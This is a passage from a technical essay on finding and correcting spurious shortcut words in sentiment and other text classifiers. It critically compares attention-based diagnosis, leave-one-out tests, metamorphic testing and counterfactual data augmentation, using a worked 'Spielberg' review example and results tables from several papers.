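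They chose the heads from correct predictions in both cases, so the experiment doesn't test whether the heads that dominate errors cause them. A direct test would remove the heads with the highest scores on wrongly flagged texts and count how many of those texts the classifier no longer flags. Even a positive result would show only which heads contribute to the errors, not which words those heads responded to. Finding the words would require examining the heads' attention weights, then deleting or replacing the highly weighted words to see whether the prediction changes.

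## Telling shortcut words from words that matter to the task

Deletion and replacement can confirm that "great" and "Spielberg" both pushed the classifier towards "positive", but they don't show what to repair. Wang and colleagues distinguish genuine words such as "great", which causally affect the correct label, from shortcuts such as the director's name.

Attention weights are unlikely to separate shortcut words from words that matter to the task, because training rewards using both. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) shows mathematically that the attention in a trained one-layer classifier selects the tokens most correlated with the labels in the dataset. The paper defines a positive token as one that occurs more often with the positive label. "Great" fits that definition, and so does "Spielberg" if his films got mostly good reviews.

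Some methods still treat words as suspect because they strongly influence the prediction. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) flags a token as potentially spurious if the size of its attribution score is above the 75th percentile for its text. In the 18-word Spielberg sentence, this rule would flag four or five words even if none were shortcuts, and "great" would probably be among them. The method then replaces the flagged words and keeps the new text only if the predicted label stays the same. If the name alone had changed the label to "positive", this check could discard the rewrite that exposed the problem.

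### Two diagnoses for one heatmap

The Spielberg heatmap could mean either that the classifier has learned that the name indicates a good review, or that the words after "however" don't override the praise in its prediction.

We can test both by changing the name, ending the sentence before "however", or making both changes. The log-odds of "positive" below are invented, and the full sentence has the same +0.8 as before.

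| Version | If the name is the problem | If the reversal is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Complete sentence | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Complete, with "Scott" for "Spielberg" | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| "Spielberg is a great spinner of a yarn" | +4.0 | +1.2 |
| "Scott is a great spinner of a yarn" | +2.7 | +1.1 |

If the error comes from the name, replacing "Scott" with "Spielberg" adds 1.3 to the classifier's score, and the words from "however" onwards subtract 3.2 with either name. If the error comes from mishandling the reversal, changing the name adds only 0.1, and the words from "however" onwards subtract only 0.4.

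A few more substitutions make the test safer:

- Use several other names, including an invented one, since "Scott" may have associations of its own.
- Put the names in a sentence without an opinion, such as "Spielberg directed this film". A difference between names there can't come from a mishandled reversal.
- Put the reversal in a sentence without a director, such as "The soup is usually great, however this time it just didn't do it for me."
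- Replace "didn't do it for me" with "disappointed me". If that corrects the label, the classifier may simply not know the idiom.

Both diagnoses can be partly right. In the middle column, the label would be correct despite the name if the second half subtracted 4.9 instead of 3.2. The name is still a shortcut, but better handling of reversals would also fix this error.

Wang and colleagues illustrate their method with the name test. In their diagram, the label changes to negative when "Lee" or "Scott" replaces "Spielberg", which supports their explanation. But the diagram shows only labels, and when a text's score is close to the decision boundary, a very small shift in the score can change the label. One sentence also can't show that a classifier relies on a name in general, so their method collects evidence from thousands of texts.

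### Searching a whole corpus for shortcuts

The method has three steps. It starts from the averaged [CLS] weights of the basic procedure and gives each one a sign according to the label the classifier chose. If $a$ is a word's weight in one text,

$$\tilde{a} = \begin{cases} a\,p_{\text{pos}} & \text{if the prediction is positive} \\ -a\,p_{\text{neg}} & \text{if the prediction is negative} \end{cases}$$

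The probability of "positive" for the Spielberg sentence is 0.69 (log-odds of +0.8), so "Spielberg" gets 0.22 × 0.69 = 0.15. "Didn't" gets +0.03, although it pushed the other way. The sign therefore describes the texts a word appears in, and it becomes informative only after averaging over many of them. With $\bar{a}_t$ for the average of word $t$ and $c_t$ for the number of times it occurs, the importance score is

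$$\hat{I}_t = \log\frac{\bar{a}_t}{\sum_{u}\bar{a}_u} - \frac{\lambda}{\log(1+c_t)}$$

The last term penalises rare words, whose average attention can be high by chance. With $\lambda = 6$, one of the values Wang and colleagues tried, the penalty is 8.7 for a word that occurs once and 1.3 for one that occurs 100 times. To rank equally, the word that occurs once would need an average attention roughly 1,600 times as high. The top-50 word lists for $\lambda = 4$ and $\lambda = 10$ share only 28 words, although Wang and colleagues consider the method fairly insensitive to $\lambda$.

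The formula also doesn't define a score for a word that occurs mainly in texts predicted negative, because its average is below 0 and a negative share has no logarithm. The top words the paper prints for SST-2 include "terrific", "impeccable" and "exhilarating", and none has a negative meaning, so the ranking may miss shortcuts towards the negative label.

In the second step, the same classifier processes a dataset from another domain. Wang and colleagues rescale the scores on each dataset to run from 0 to 1, then take the difference between each word's two scores. If "great" scored 0.95 on film reviews and 0.90 on restaurant reviews, the difference would be 0.05. If "Spielberg" scored 0.85 and 0.10, the difference would be 0.75, which would put the name high on the list of suspected shortcuts.

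This comparison also flags genuine words that belong to one domain, such as "ambitious" for films or "delicious" for restaurants. The third step tries to remove these from the list. For each suspected word, the method finds similar words in a set of word vectors and two knowledge bases, substitutes them in every sentence containing the suspected word, and measures the change in accuracy. A large change suggests a shortcut, while a small one suggests a genuine word, since the classifier handles its synonyms equally well, and the method drops that word from the list.

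The classifier changed its label for one kitchen review from negative to positive when "loaf" replaced "bread". The new text read "keep loaf I made fresh", so the bad grammar may have partly caused the change. Replacing words can also miss a shortcut that covers a whole group of words. If the classifier had learned to favour every famous director, swapping one director's name for another would barely affect the prediction, and the name would be mistaken for a word that matters to the task.

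### How many of the suspects were shortcuts

Wang and colleagues showed each suspected word, with sample sentences, to three crowdworkers and asked them whether the word determined the sentiment. The table gives the share of the top-ranked words that the workers confirmed as shortcuts. The paper labels the rows for each dataset as methods 1, 2 and 3, but they are cumulative steps, since its caption describes the figures as precision "after each step".

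| Dataset | Steps applied | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| SST-2 | 1 and 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| SST-2 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Yelp | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Yelp | 1 and 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Yelp | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Amazon Kitchen | 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Amazon Kitchen | 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
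| Amazon Kitchen | 1, 2 and 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On SST-2, none of the ten words with the highest attention scores was a shortcut, so retraining the classifier to ignore them would have removed good evidence. Even after all three steps, crowdworkers judged six of the top ten words to be relevant to the task.

The higher figures for the other datasets are harder to interpret. The top kitchen words include "utensils", "thermometer" and brand names such as "Cuisinart". Few people would say that these determine sentiment, so random words might also have scored well, and the paper reports no such baseline. The Yelp figures come from a classifier trained on SST-2 film reviews, so it can't have learned from Yelp's labels that "burgers" or "bartenders" go with good reviews. Those words are therefore not shortcuts in the usual sense, even though they attract attention and are neutral.

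Attention mattered less than the two filters. When Wang and colleagues replaced attention with integrated gradients in the first step and kept the rest the same, precision among the top 50 rose slightly, to 0.34 on SST-2 and 0.60 on Yelp. Among the top ten it fell slightly, to 0.30 and 0.50. A better starting list might still help. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, report that averaging attention over heads has proved unreliable for generative models. Their method learns how much weight to give each head from the effects of removing tokens, and its scores perform about as well as those from methods that need many removals for every text.

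Wang and colleagues ran a clearer test on a second task, where they knew the shortcuts beforehand. The classifier had to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, in a dataset that Pruthi and colleagues had skewed so that most surgeons were men and most physicians were women. Twelve gendered words, such as "she" and "mr.", should therefore act as shortcuts. Six of them were among the method's top ten words, and nine were among its top 50. So attention can help find a strong shortcut, at least when the training data have an obvious skew.

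### What masking the shortcuts changed

Wang and colleagues then masked the shortcuts that people had confirmed, either in the training texts before retraining, in the test texts only, or in both. They tested sentiment classifiers on reviews from other domains, which are out-of-distribution data:

| Trained on → tested on | No masking | Masked in training | Masked in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → Kitchen | 87.43 | 87.72 | 87.76 |
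| SST-2 → Electronics | 84.30 | 84.13 | 83.74 |
| Kitchen → SST-2 | 71.45 | 72.82 | 72.82 |
| Kitchen → Electronics | 98.22 | 98.60 | 98.62 |
| Electronics → SST-2 | 73.05 | 74.08 | 74.08 |
| Electronics → Kitchen | 98.79 | 98.79 | 98.80 |

Accuracy rose by more than a point in two of the six cases, both with classifiers trained on product reviews and tested on film reviews. In the other four, it changed by less than 0.6 points, with the SST-2 classifier getting slightly worse on electronics reviews.

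The most direct test of error repair used kitchen reviews that contained a shortcut. The paper reports that retraining corrected 0.24 of the original classifier's errors. This presumably means 24%, because the original accuracy was 99.15% and 0.24% of so few errors would probably be less than one review. But accuracy on all reviews containing a shortcut was still 99.15% after retraining, so the new classifier must have made about as many new errors as it corrected. Masking the shortcut words only at test time corrected fewer errors (0.18) but gave a slightly higher accuracy of 99.21%.

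The fairness results come from the occupation classifier:

| Gendered words masked | Men | Women | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 94.02 | 99.50 | 5.48 | 97.46 |
| In test texts | 92.28 | 96.36 | 4.08 | 94.84 |
| In training texts | 93.26 | 92.40 | 0.86 | 92.66 |
| In both | 94.46 | 99.06 | 4.60 | 97.34 |

Masking in training nearly closed the gap, but by lowering accuracy for women by 7.1 points. Accuracy for men also fell slightly. Overall accuracy fell by 4.8 points, which is more than Wang and colleagues suggest when they describe a fairer model whose performance may degrade slightly. Some loss is expected if the test data have the same skew as the training data, because gender then helps to predict the test labels too. Masking in both training and testing kept almost all the accuracy but left most of the gap. The classifier may have inferred gender from unmasked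 words, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Comparing the classifier with a human reader

Ren and Xiong (2023), in *HuaSLIM*, replace the second dataset with a model of human reading. They reason that a shortcut is a word that matters a lot to the classifier and little to a reader. First, they score how strongly the classifier's attention links a word $t$ to a label $y$:

$$\mathrm{ALMI}(t,y) = p(t,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid t)}{p(y)}$$

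This is a standard measure of how often a word and a label occur together, but it uses sums of attention weights instead of counts. $p(t,y)$ is the share of all attention in the training data that falls on $t$ in texts labelled $y$. The word scores highly if it gets a lot of attention, mostly in texts with that label.

They calculate the same score from human attention, rescale both to run from 0 to 1, and combine them into a shortcut degree:

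$$\frac{I^{n} - I^{h}}{I^{n}}$$

If "Spielberg" scored $I^n = 0.8$ from the classifier's attention and $I^h = 0.2$ from human attention, its shortcut degree would be 0.75. If "great" scored $I^n = 0.9$ and $I^h = 0.8$, its shortcut degree would be 0.11.

Recording eye movements is expensive, so Ren and Xiong simulate human attention with EZ-Reader, a cognitive model of how long people look at each word. They give it only the text, so the simulated reader isn't looking for an opinion or checking a claim. People also tend to look longer at rare words, so a surname might get a high human attention score and be mistaken for a word that matters to the task.

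To test the scores, Ren and Xiong masked the 5% of words that each method ranked highest, retrained BERT-base, and measured accuracy on test sets in which common shortcuts fail. In HANS, two sentences share many words but one may not follow from the other. In the Symmetric sets, words such as "not" no longer predict whether a claim is false. PAWS has pairs of questions with the same words in a different order.

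| How the masked words were chosen | HANS | Symmetric 1 | Symmetric 2 | PAWS, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 61.5 | 55.3 | 63.1 | 23.2 |
| Word counts | 62.7 | 56.4 | 64.1 | 35.7 |
| Classifier's attention (ALMI) | 64.5 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 37.8 |
| Human attention (ALMI) | 64.0 | 56.9 | 64.6 | 37.2 |
| Shortcut degree | 65.1 | 58.9 | 67.5 | 40.7 |

Shortcut degree gave the best results throughout, 0.6 to 2.9 points above the classifier's attention alone. But masking words chosen by human attention, which should include many that matter to the task, helped almost as much as masking words chosen by the classifier's attention. Part of the gain may therefore come from masking any words closely tied to a label. Masking randomly selected words would have been a useful comparison. HANS and PAWS also target overlap between sentences, which isn't a property of any one word, and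 Ren and Xiong acknowledge that their method covers only single-word shortcuts.

Their full system also retrains the classifier with less confident targets for texts that contain many suspected shortcuts. Distinguishing genuine from spurious words mattered more in this system. Without that distinction, accuracy fell from 70.1 to 66.3 on HANS and from 52.7 to 39.7 on the PAWS pairs with different meanings.

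### Comparing word meanings before and after training

Shortcuts can also show up in the vectors that represent words. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) compares a word's nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning on SST-2, the neighbours of "spielberg" included "spiegel", "rosenberg" and "goldberg"; afterwards, they included "exquisite", "dedicated" and "remarkable". Training had moved the name close to words of praise, which is more direct evidence than a high attention weight that the classifier had learned to treat the name as a sign of positive sentiment.

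The method scores a word by feeding its 100 nearest neighbours to the classifier and measuring how much the average probability of one label changes with fine-tuning. It doesn't use attention weights or need a second dataset. To test it on planted shortcuts, the researchers filtered a set of Amazon reviews so that "movie" occurred with negative labels and "book" with positive ones. The score of "movie" was 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on unfiltered ones. "Film", which they had not tied to a label, scored 0.03 in both cases.

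Naturally occurring shortcuts were harder to find. On SST-2, annotators confirmed 0.60 of the top ten words and 0.53 of the top 50 as shortcuts, compared with 0.40 and 0.32 for Wang and colleagues. The comparison is loose because the annotators judged whether a word was causally related to the task's labels, whereas Wang and colleagues' crowdworkers judged the word in sample sentences.

A word judged in isolation can look like a shortcut even when the task depends on it. The confirmed SST-2 shortcuts include "not", and those in Wang and colleagues' Yelp list include "cannot". Neither word has a sentiment of its own, so a classifier is wrong to treat either as a sign of a bad review. But a classifier retrained to ignore "not" would fail on both "not bad" and "not good".

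*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* proposes a repair that doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut. It keeps the language model close to its state before fine-tuning, so that words keep their old neighbours. On reviews containing "book" or "movie", ordinary training on the filtered data gave an accuracy of 53.3%, about the same as guessing. A penalty on changes to the model's parameters raised this to 91.3%, and training only a set of added prompt vectors raised it to 92.9%, close to the 95.6% of a model trained on unfiltered data. On test data with the same bias as the training data, accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 points with either method. But the planted correlations were very strong. The approach also assumes that the original model has no relevant bias, and the paper acknowledges that it can't deal with faulty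 associations from pretraining.

### Rewrites that keep the meaning

The substitutions for the Spielberg sentence assume that the new text should have the same label as the old one. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. They make a change that should not affect the output and report a failure if it does. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, tested whether attribution scores help choose which word to change. They used four small classifiers on film reviews, news topics and GitHub issues (reports from software users).

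For each correctly classified text, they ranked the words by attention, integrated gradients or occlusion. Occlusion is a variant of the leave-one-out test that masks a word instead of deleting it. A language model then weakened or removed the top-ranked word, for example by changing "superb" to "good". Two automatic checks rejected rewrites that changed the meaning too much or read unnaturally.

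Occlusion was the best method for choosing which word to change for all the classifiers, ahead of attention and integrated gradients, but its advantage over choosing at random was modest. On average, 4.63% of the rewrites changed the label and passed both checks when the word was chosen using occlusion, compared with 3.91% for a random word. The method of changing the text mattered more, with language model rewrites exposing verified failures in 4.27% of cases and plain deletion in 1.48%.

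On SST-2, deleting the word that occlusion ranked highest changed DistilBERT's label in 17.57% of cases, but the rewrite also passed the checks in only 1.71% of cases. So about nine in ten of those label changes are poor evidence of a fault. However, the checks are strict, and people judged that many of the rejected rewrites still deserved their original label, so the share of real failures is probably higher than 1.71%. The checks may also be too lenient in some cases. One of the paper's examples scores well enough to pass but adds "albeit terrible" to a description of a film's fresh perspective, which arguably makes the review negative.

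Chen and Besenk also examined the words behind 2,320 verified failures. Nearly half of these words were nouns or names. In one case, removing "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed the predicted topic. The agency that distributed a story doesn't determine its topic, so "(AFP)" is a clear shortcut word.

Another of Chen and Besenk's examples, like the Spielberg sentence, can be diagnosed in two ways. BART-large misclassified bug reports that lacked the word "bug", even when they described an error message. Chen and Besenk call this reliance on a keyword. But "bug" is reasonable evidence for a bug report, and the classifier should probably keep using it. The fault may be that it can't use the error message when the keyword is absent, and making it ignore "bug" would not teach it to use the error message.

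### Suppressing influential words

Suppressing a word that a model needs can do more harm than leaving a shortcut in place. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, measured this in four generative models that reason step by step, using questions about arithmetic, general knowledge and common misconceptions. These models are not text classifiers, but the experiment compares suppressing words chosen by attention with suppressing words chosen by measured influence.

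To suppress a word, the researchers set its key and value vectors to zero in every layer and had the model answer again. In one condition, they suppressed the 5% of prompt tokens that received the most attention. In their own method, they removed each prompt word in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. They went through the words from most to least influential, asking the model whether its answer depended on each one, and suppressed the first word for which the model answered no. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks.

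| Model | No suppression | Most-attended tokens | Influential word judged irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 67.5 | 66.8 | 71.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 76.2 | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 69.9 | 68.9 | 71.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.5 | 67.9 | 79.6 |

Suppressing the most-attended tokens lowered average accuracy in every model, by more than ten points in the largest. Attention did partly reflect influence. In the smallest model, words whose removal changed the next predicted word received 1.7 to 4.1 times the average attention. But the reasoning required some of those words, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that attention can't separate them from the rest. They therefore consider leave-one-out detection necessary.

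Leave-one-out detection alone was worse still. When they suppressed the most influential word without checking whether it was relevant, the smallest model's accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems fell from 72.3% to 44.2%, probably because that word was often a number in the problem. With the relevance check, accuracy rose to 81.2%. Measuring influence also helped. Across two benchmarks and two models, suppressing the most influential irrelevant word gained 3.9 points on average, compared with 1.5 for a randomly chosen irrelevant word.

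The relevance check would need changes before use on a sentiment classifier. Its instructions to the model describe numbers as almost always necessary and common function words as almost always filler. The words it selected were mostly connectives, pronouns, determiners and negations. In the Spielberg sentence, a check with that bias could approve suppressing "however" and "didn't", the words the classifier most needs.

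## Retraining on new examples built around the diagnosed words

New training examples can weaken the correlation between a director's name and one label. Suppose that 36 positive and 4 negative training reviews mention Spielberg (invented numbers), in a large dataset where both labels are equally common. A naive Bayes classifier, which adds up a fixed contribution from every word, would give the name this contribution to the log-odds of "positive":

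$$\log\frac{n_+}{n_-} = \log\frac{36}{4} \approx +2.2$$

Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative reviews that contain the name. Adding 32 negative reviews that mention Spielberg would make the counts equal and reduce the contribution to 0. A neural network doesn't count words this directly, but training also pushes it to use any feature that predicts the label, and a name that occurs equally often with both labels doesn't predict either one by itself.

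The new reviews need to vary in wording. Near-copies of one sentence would produce the same counts, but a network could learn to identify the copies by their other words and still treat the name as praise everywhere else.

### A training set for each diagnosis

The two diagnoses of the Spielberg sentence need different examples. One diagnosis is that the classifier links the name with praise, and the other is that the reversal fails to override the praise.

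| Diagnosis | New training text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Spielberg has made a gripping film. | positive |
| Name | Spielberg has made a tedious film. | negative |
| Name | Scott has made a gripping film. | positive |
| Name | Scott has made a tedious film. | negative |
| Reversal | The series is usually great, however this instalment is dull. | negative |
| Reversal | The series is usually dull, however this instalment is great. | positive |
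| Reversal | The series is usually great, and so is this instalment. | positive |
| Reversal | The series is usually dull, and so is this instalment. | negative |

In the name set, each director occurs once with each label, so only "gripping" and "tedious" predict the label. In the reversal set, the two sentences with "however" contain exactly the same words, so a classifier has to use word order to tell them apart. Because of the two sentences with "and so is", it can't succeed by always ignoring the adjective in the first half. A real training set would need many such groups, with different names, opinions and sentence structures.

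Adding only negative Spielberg reviews is riskier. With 100 of them, the counts become 36 positive and 104 negative, and the name's contribution in naive Bayes falls to −1.1, so the name is still a shortcut but now counts as evidence of a bad review. Adding only 32 balances the counts at 36 each, but a network can also learn combinations of words. If every new review praises Spielberg and then criticizes the film, the network may learn that his name together with "however" means "negative", and it would then mislabel a review that begins with a complaint about him and ends in praise. The danger is greatest when a developer fine-tunes an existing classifier on the additions alone, because the new training data pairs the name with only one label. The same risk applies to "however" if all the new reviews that use it turn from praise to criticism.

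The two sets can also help decide between the diagnoses. A developer could retrain one copy of the classifier on each set and repeat the substitutions from the previous section. If the name was the problem, retraining on the name set should reduce the effect of replacing "Spielberg" with "Scott". If the reversal was the problem, retraining on the reversal set should make the words after "however" subtract more from the score. The original sentence's label is a poor test, because better handling of reversals could correct it under either diagnosis.

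### Replacing segments of misclassified texts

Jiang, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Text Classification via Attentive and Targeted Mixing Data Augmentation*, automated the step from an error to a new example. They believe that many errors occur because a classifier neglects the important part of a text and concentrates on another part. Their method, ATMIX, cuts out the part that the classifier seems to concentrate on:

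1. Train the classifier for one pass over the data and list the training texts that it still misclassifies.
2. Split every text into segments at the punctuation marks, and score each segment.
3. In a misclassified text, replace the segment with the highest score. The replacement is the lowest-scoring segment of a correctly classified text with the same correct label. The new text keeps that label.
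4. Repeat this with up to 200 randomly chosen partner texts, which gives many candidates for each misclassified text.
5. Keep the one or two candidates that a selection rule ranks highest.
6. Add them to the original training data, train for another pass, and start again from the errors that remain.

Jiang, Chu and colleagues call the segment score attention. It compares the vector $Q$ that the classifier computes for a segment with the vector $K$ that it computes for the whole text:

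$$\mathrm{AT}(Q,K) = \log\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

This score measures how similar a segment's final vector is to the text's final vector. Its formula looks like the one for self-attention, but it doesn't use any of the attention weights inside BERT. The score may still be informative about errors, because if the classifier has wrongly labelled a text positive, the text's vector probably resembles those of its positive-sounding segments. But ATMIX's results are not evidence about heatmaps made from a model's own attention weights.

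The selection rule favors candidates whose vectors differ from that of the misclassified text in the same direction as the weights $W$ of the classification layer. Jiang, Chu and colleagues derive the rule from the gradient of the loss, which they write as $W$ times a constant between −1 and 0. Because the constant is negative, the gradient points away from $W$, but they treat the two directions as the same. The derivation therefore doesn't establish whether the rule picks texts that are harder or easier for the classifier. The rule still gave better results on both SST datasets than picking candidates at random.

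The comma divides the Spielberg sentence into two segments. Suppose that "Spielberg is a great spinner of a yarn" gets the higher score, and ATMIX replaces it with "the film runs for two hours", a segment from a correctly classified negative review. The new training text is "The film runs for two hours, however this time he just didn't do it for me", with the label "negative". It may teach the classifier to associate "didn't do it for me" with negative reviews. But it contains neither the name nor the praise, so the counts for "Spielberg" stay at 36 and 4, and the second half has no praise to override. ATMIX can therefore help the classifier use words it neglected, but it leaves a shortcut's correlation with the label almost unchanged.

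The result is worse if the other segment gets the higher score, because ATMIX would then produce "Spielberg is a great spinner of a yarn, the film runs for two hours" and label it negative, training the classifier on a wrong label. Jiang, Chu and colleagues rely on the observation that mixing texts with the same sentiment usually preserves it. This is less reliable for misclassified texts, which often contain strong words that point to the wrong label.

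The table shows accuracy with BERT-base as the classifier. In SST-1, the film-review sentences are sorted into five grades instead of two. The third column gives the best result from four other methods that mix training texts without singling out the misclassified ones.

| Dataset | BERT | Best other mixing method | ATMIX | ATMIX with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.96 | 92.16 | 92.67 | 92.24 |
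| SST-1 | 53.86 | 54.19 | 54.41 | 54.49 |
| IMDb | 89.96 | 90.37 | 90.90 | 90.73 |
| Yelp, two labels | 92.05 | 92.28 | 92.61 | 92.48 |
| Yelp, five labels | 56.85 | 56.64 | 56.96 | 57.05 |

ATMIX removed about 9% of BERT's errors on SST-2 and on IMDb. That is 13 fewer errors in 1,821 test sentences on SST-2, and 235 fewer in 25,000 reviews on IMDb. These figures are averages over five runs, but the paper doesn't give the spread between runs, so it is hard to say how much of the SST-2 gain is chance. Replacing two words in each new text with synonyms, which should have added variety, reduced the gain on SST-2 by more than half.

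ATMIX improved accuracy less consistently with other classifiers. With a convolutional network and with ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, accuracy fell in 3 of 12 combinations of dataset and setting, although Jiang, Chu and colleagues conclude that ATMIX always improved on the original model.

The most interesting comparison varies which texts ATMIX modifies. On SST-2, accuracy was 92.67 when it modified misclassified texts, 91.96 when it modified correctly classified ones, and 91.92 when it modified all of them. Plain BERT also scored 91.96, so ATMIX improved on it only when modifying misclassified texts alone. On SST-1, modifying correctly classified texts lowered accuracy to 53.17, below plain BERT.

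Two other differences could explain part of this result. First, modifying all 6,920 SST-2 training sentences, with two new texts for each, adds 13,840 examples per pass, far more than modifying only the errors. Accuracy tended to fall when the researchers generated more than two new texts per error, so the larger number of examples may itself have lowered accuracy. Second, the highest-scoring segment in a correctly classified text is probably the one that justifies the label, so the label may no longer fit the text once that segment is removed.

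The paper does not test replacing a random segment of each misclassified text while keeping everything else the same. If accuracy on SST-2 still reached 92.6, the benefit would come from extra training on difficult texts, and the segment scores would be unnecessary.

One result suggests that the scores matter less than the method's rationale implies. Jiang, Chu and colleagues marked the most important segment in 200 SST-2 test sentences and checked how often the classifier scored that segment highest. Agreement rose from 69.5% to 70.0% after ATMIX, a difference of one sentence. On IMDb it rose from 21.9% to 22.3%. So accuracy improved with hardly any sign that the classifier had shifted its focus to the segments people consider important.

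### Using attention to choose a replacement word

Kim and Hwang (2024), in *All You Need is Attention*, did include a random baseline. Their method, LADAM, feeds BERT a random training sentence together with a second one that has the same label. It picks a random word in the first sentence and replaces it with the word in the second sentence to which it gives the highest attention weight. The replacement is expected to be similar in meaning. From "a cat sat on the mat" and "a dog lay on the rug", LADAM can produce "a dog sat on the mat", but also "a cat sat on the dog".

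LADAM ignores whether the classifier got a sentence right and doesn't use attention to choose which word to replace, so it doesn't diagnose anything. The experiment is still useful here because it separates the benefit of attention from the benefit of changing words at all. The table gives F1 scores for BERT-base.

| Dataset | No new examples | Random replacement | Attention-guided replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
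| Customer reviews (CR) | 87.62 | 94.64 | 95.70 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 94.03 | 97.52 | 98.12 |
| Subjective or objective (SUBJ) | 95.40 | 97.70 | 98.74 |
| News phrases (MPQA) | 90.57 | 89.65 | 90.85 |
| Question types (TREC) | 94.58 | 94.50 | 94.78 |

On SST-2, random replacement produced 3.49 of the 4.09 points gained, or 85%. The remaining 0.60 points are no larger than the uncertainty that the variation between five runs implies. Attention-guided replacement did come out ahead on all five datasets, so it probably helps a little. But without the middle column, the whole gain on SST-2 would have looked like evidence for attention. (ATMIX's SST-2 scores come from a different split of the data and a different training set-up, so they aren't comparable with these.)

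### Finding what the errors have in common

New examples can also start from a pattern in the errors, without any word scores. Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022), in *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, learned such patterns from RoBERTa's errors on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They ran the model on questions it had not trained on and recorded which ones it got wrong. They described each question by the words in it and in its correct answer, and by more general terms for those words, such as "American state" for "Texas". A program then searched for simple rules that predict an error.

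They ended up with 81 rules that covered 60.8% of the errors. According to one rule, RoBERTa was wrong on 70% of the questions whose answer was an American state. This kind of diagnosis uses the model's successes as well as its failures. In the Spielberg case, it would mean comparing the error rate on negative reviews that mention him with the rate on other negative reviews.

To repair the errors, Gao and colleagues picked 11 rules and collected the Wikipedia sentences that contained their keywords or more specific terms, along with the neighbouring sentences. They trained RoBERTa on this text, then again on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy on the test questions rose from 72.1% to 72.45%, which corrects about one error in 80. A method that generated new training questions without using the rules had reached 72.6%. Gao and colleagues didn't train another copy of RoBERTa on an equal amount of random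 Wikipedia text, so the gain may not be due to the rules.

Still, the choice of material suits the diagnosis. If a model lacks a fact, as in the *Schindler's List* example, text about the missing subject might supply it, whereas balancing words against labels won't.

### Counterfactual examples

A counterfactual example is a text edited as little as possible to change its correct label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to rewrite about 2,500 IMDb reviews in this way. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes", and the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Workers needed roughly five minutes per review in the pilot studies.

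The method can remove a shortcut that nobody has identified. In the original reviews, "horror" occurs more often with negative labels. A worker who makes a negative horror review positive has no reason to change the word "horror", so it appears in one negative and one positive review. Simple linear classifiers trained only on original reviews, or only on revised ones, gave words such as "horror" and "romantic" large weights. When Kaushik and colleagues combined the two sets, those words no longer predicted the label.

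Kaushik and colleagues also controlled for the amount of data. They compared classifiers trained on 3,400 original reviews with classifiers trained on 1,700 original reviews and their 1,700 revisions.

| Test texts | LSTM, all original | LSTM, half revised | BERT, all original | BERT, half revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original IMDb reviews | 80.4 | 81.5 | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Revised IMDb reviews | 59.6 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
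| Amazon reviews | 65.9 | 82.7 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Tweets | 55.3 | 68.7 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 78.0 | 86.2 | 85.3 | 89.4 |

The gains on revised reviews come partly from familiarity, because the same pool of workers wrote the training and test revisions under the same instructions. BERT could tell an original review from a revised one 77.3% of the time, so the revisions have a recognisable style. The results on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are better evidence, since no crowdworker had edited those texts. BERT gained 3.6 to 5.1 points on them and lost 1.7 points on original IMDb reviews. That loss is acceptable if the classifier has to handle other kinds of text.

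Revision can weaken or strengthen the shortcut, depending on which reviews people revise. In the invented dataset with 36 positive and 4 negative Spielberg reviews, revising all 40 adds 36 negative and 4 positive ones, which gives 40 of each. But someone repairing errors might revise only the misclassified reviews. If those are the 4 negative ones, their revisions are positive, and the counts become 40 positive and 4 negative, which makes the shortcut slightly stronger. The procedure therefore needs to start from the texts that contain the suspicious word, most of which the classifier gets right.

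### When counterfactual examples fail

Later studies found much less benefit on natural language inference, the task of judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) used the sentence pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had collected for this task. They trained RoBERTa separately on three sets: 1,700 original pairs, the same pairs plus their revisions (8,300 in all), and 8,300 ordinary pairs without revisions. They then tested each trained model on MNLI, which covers the same task with more varied texts.

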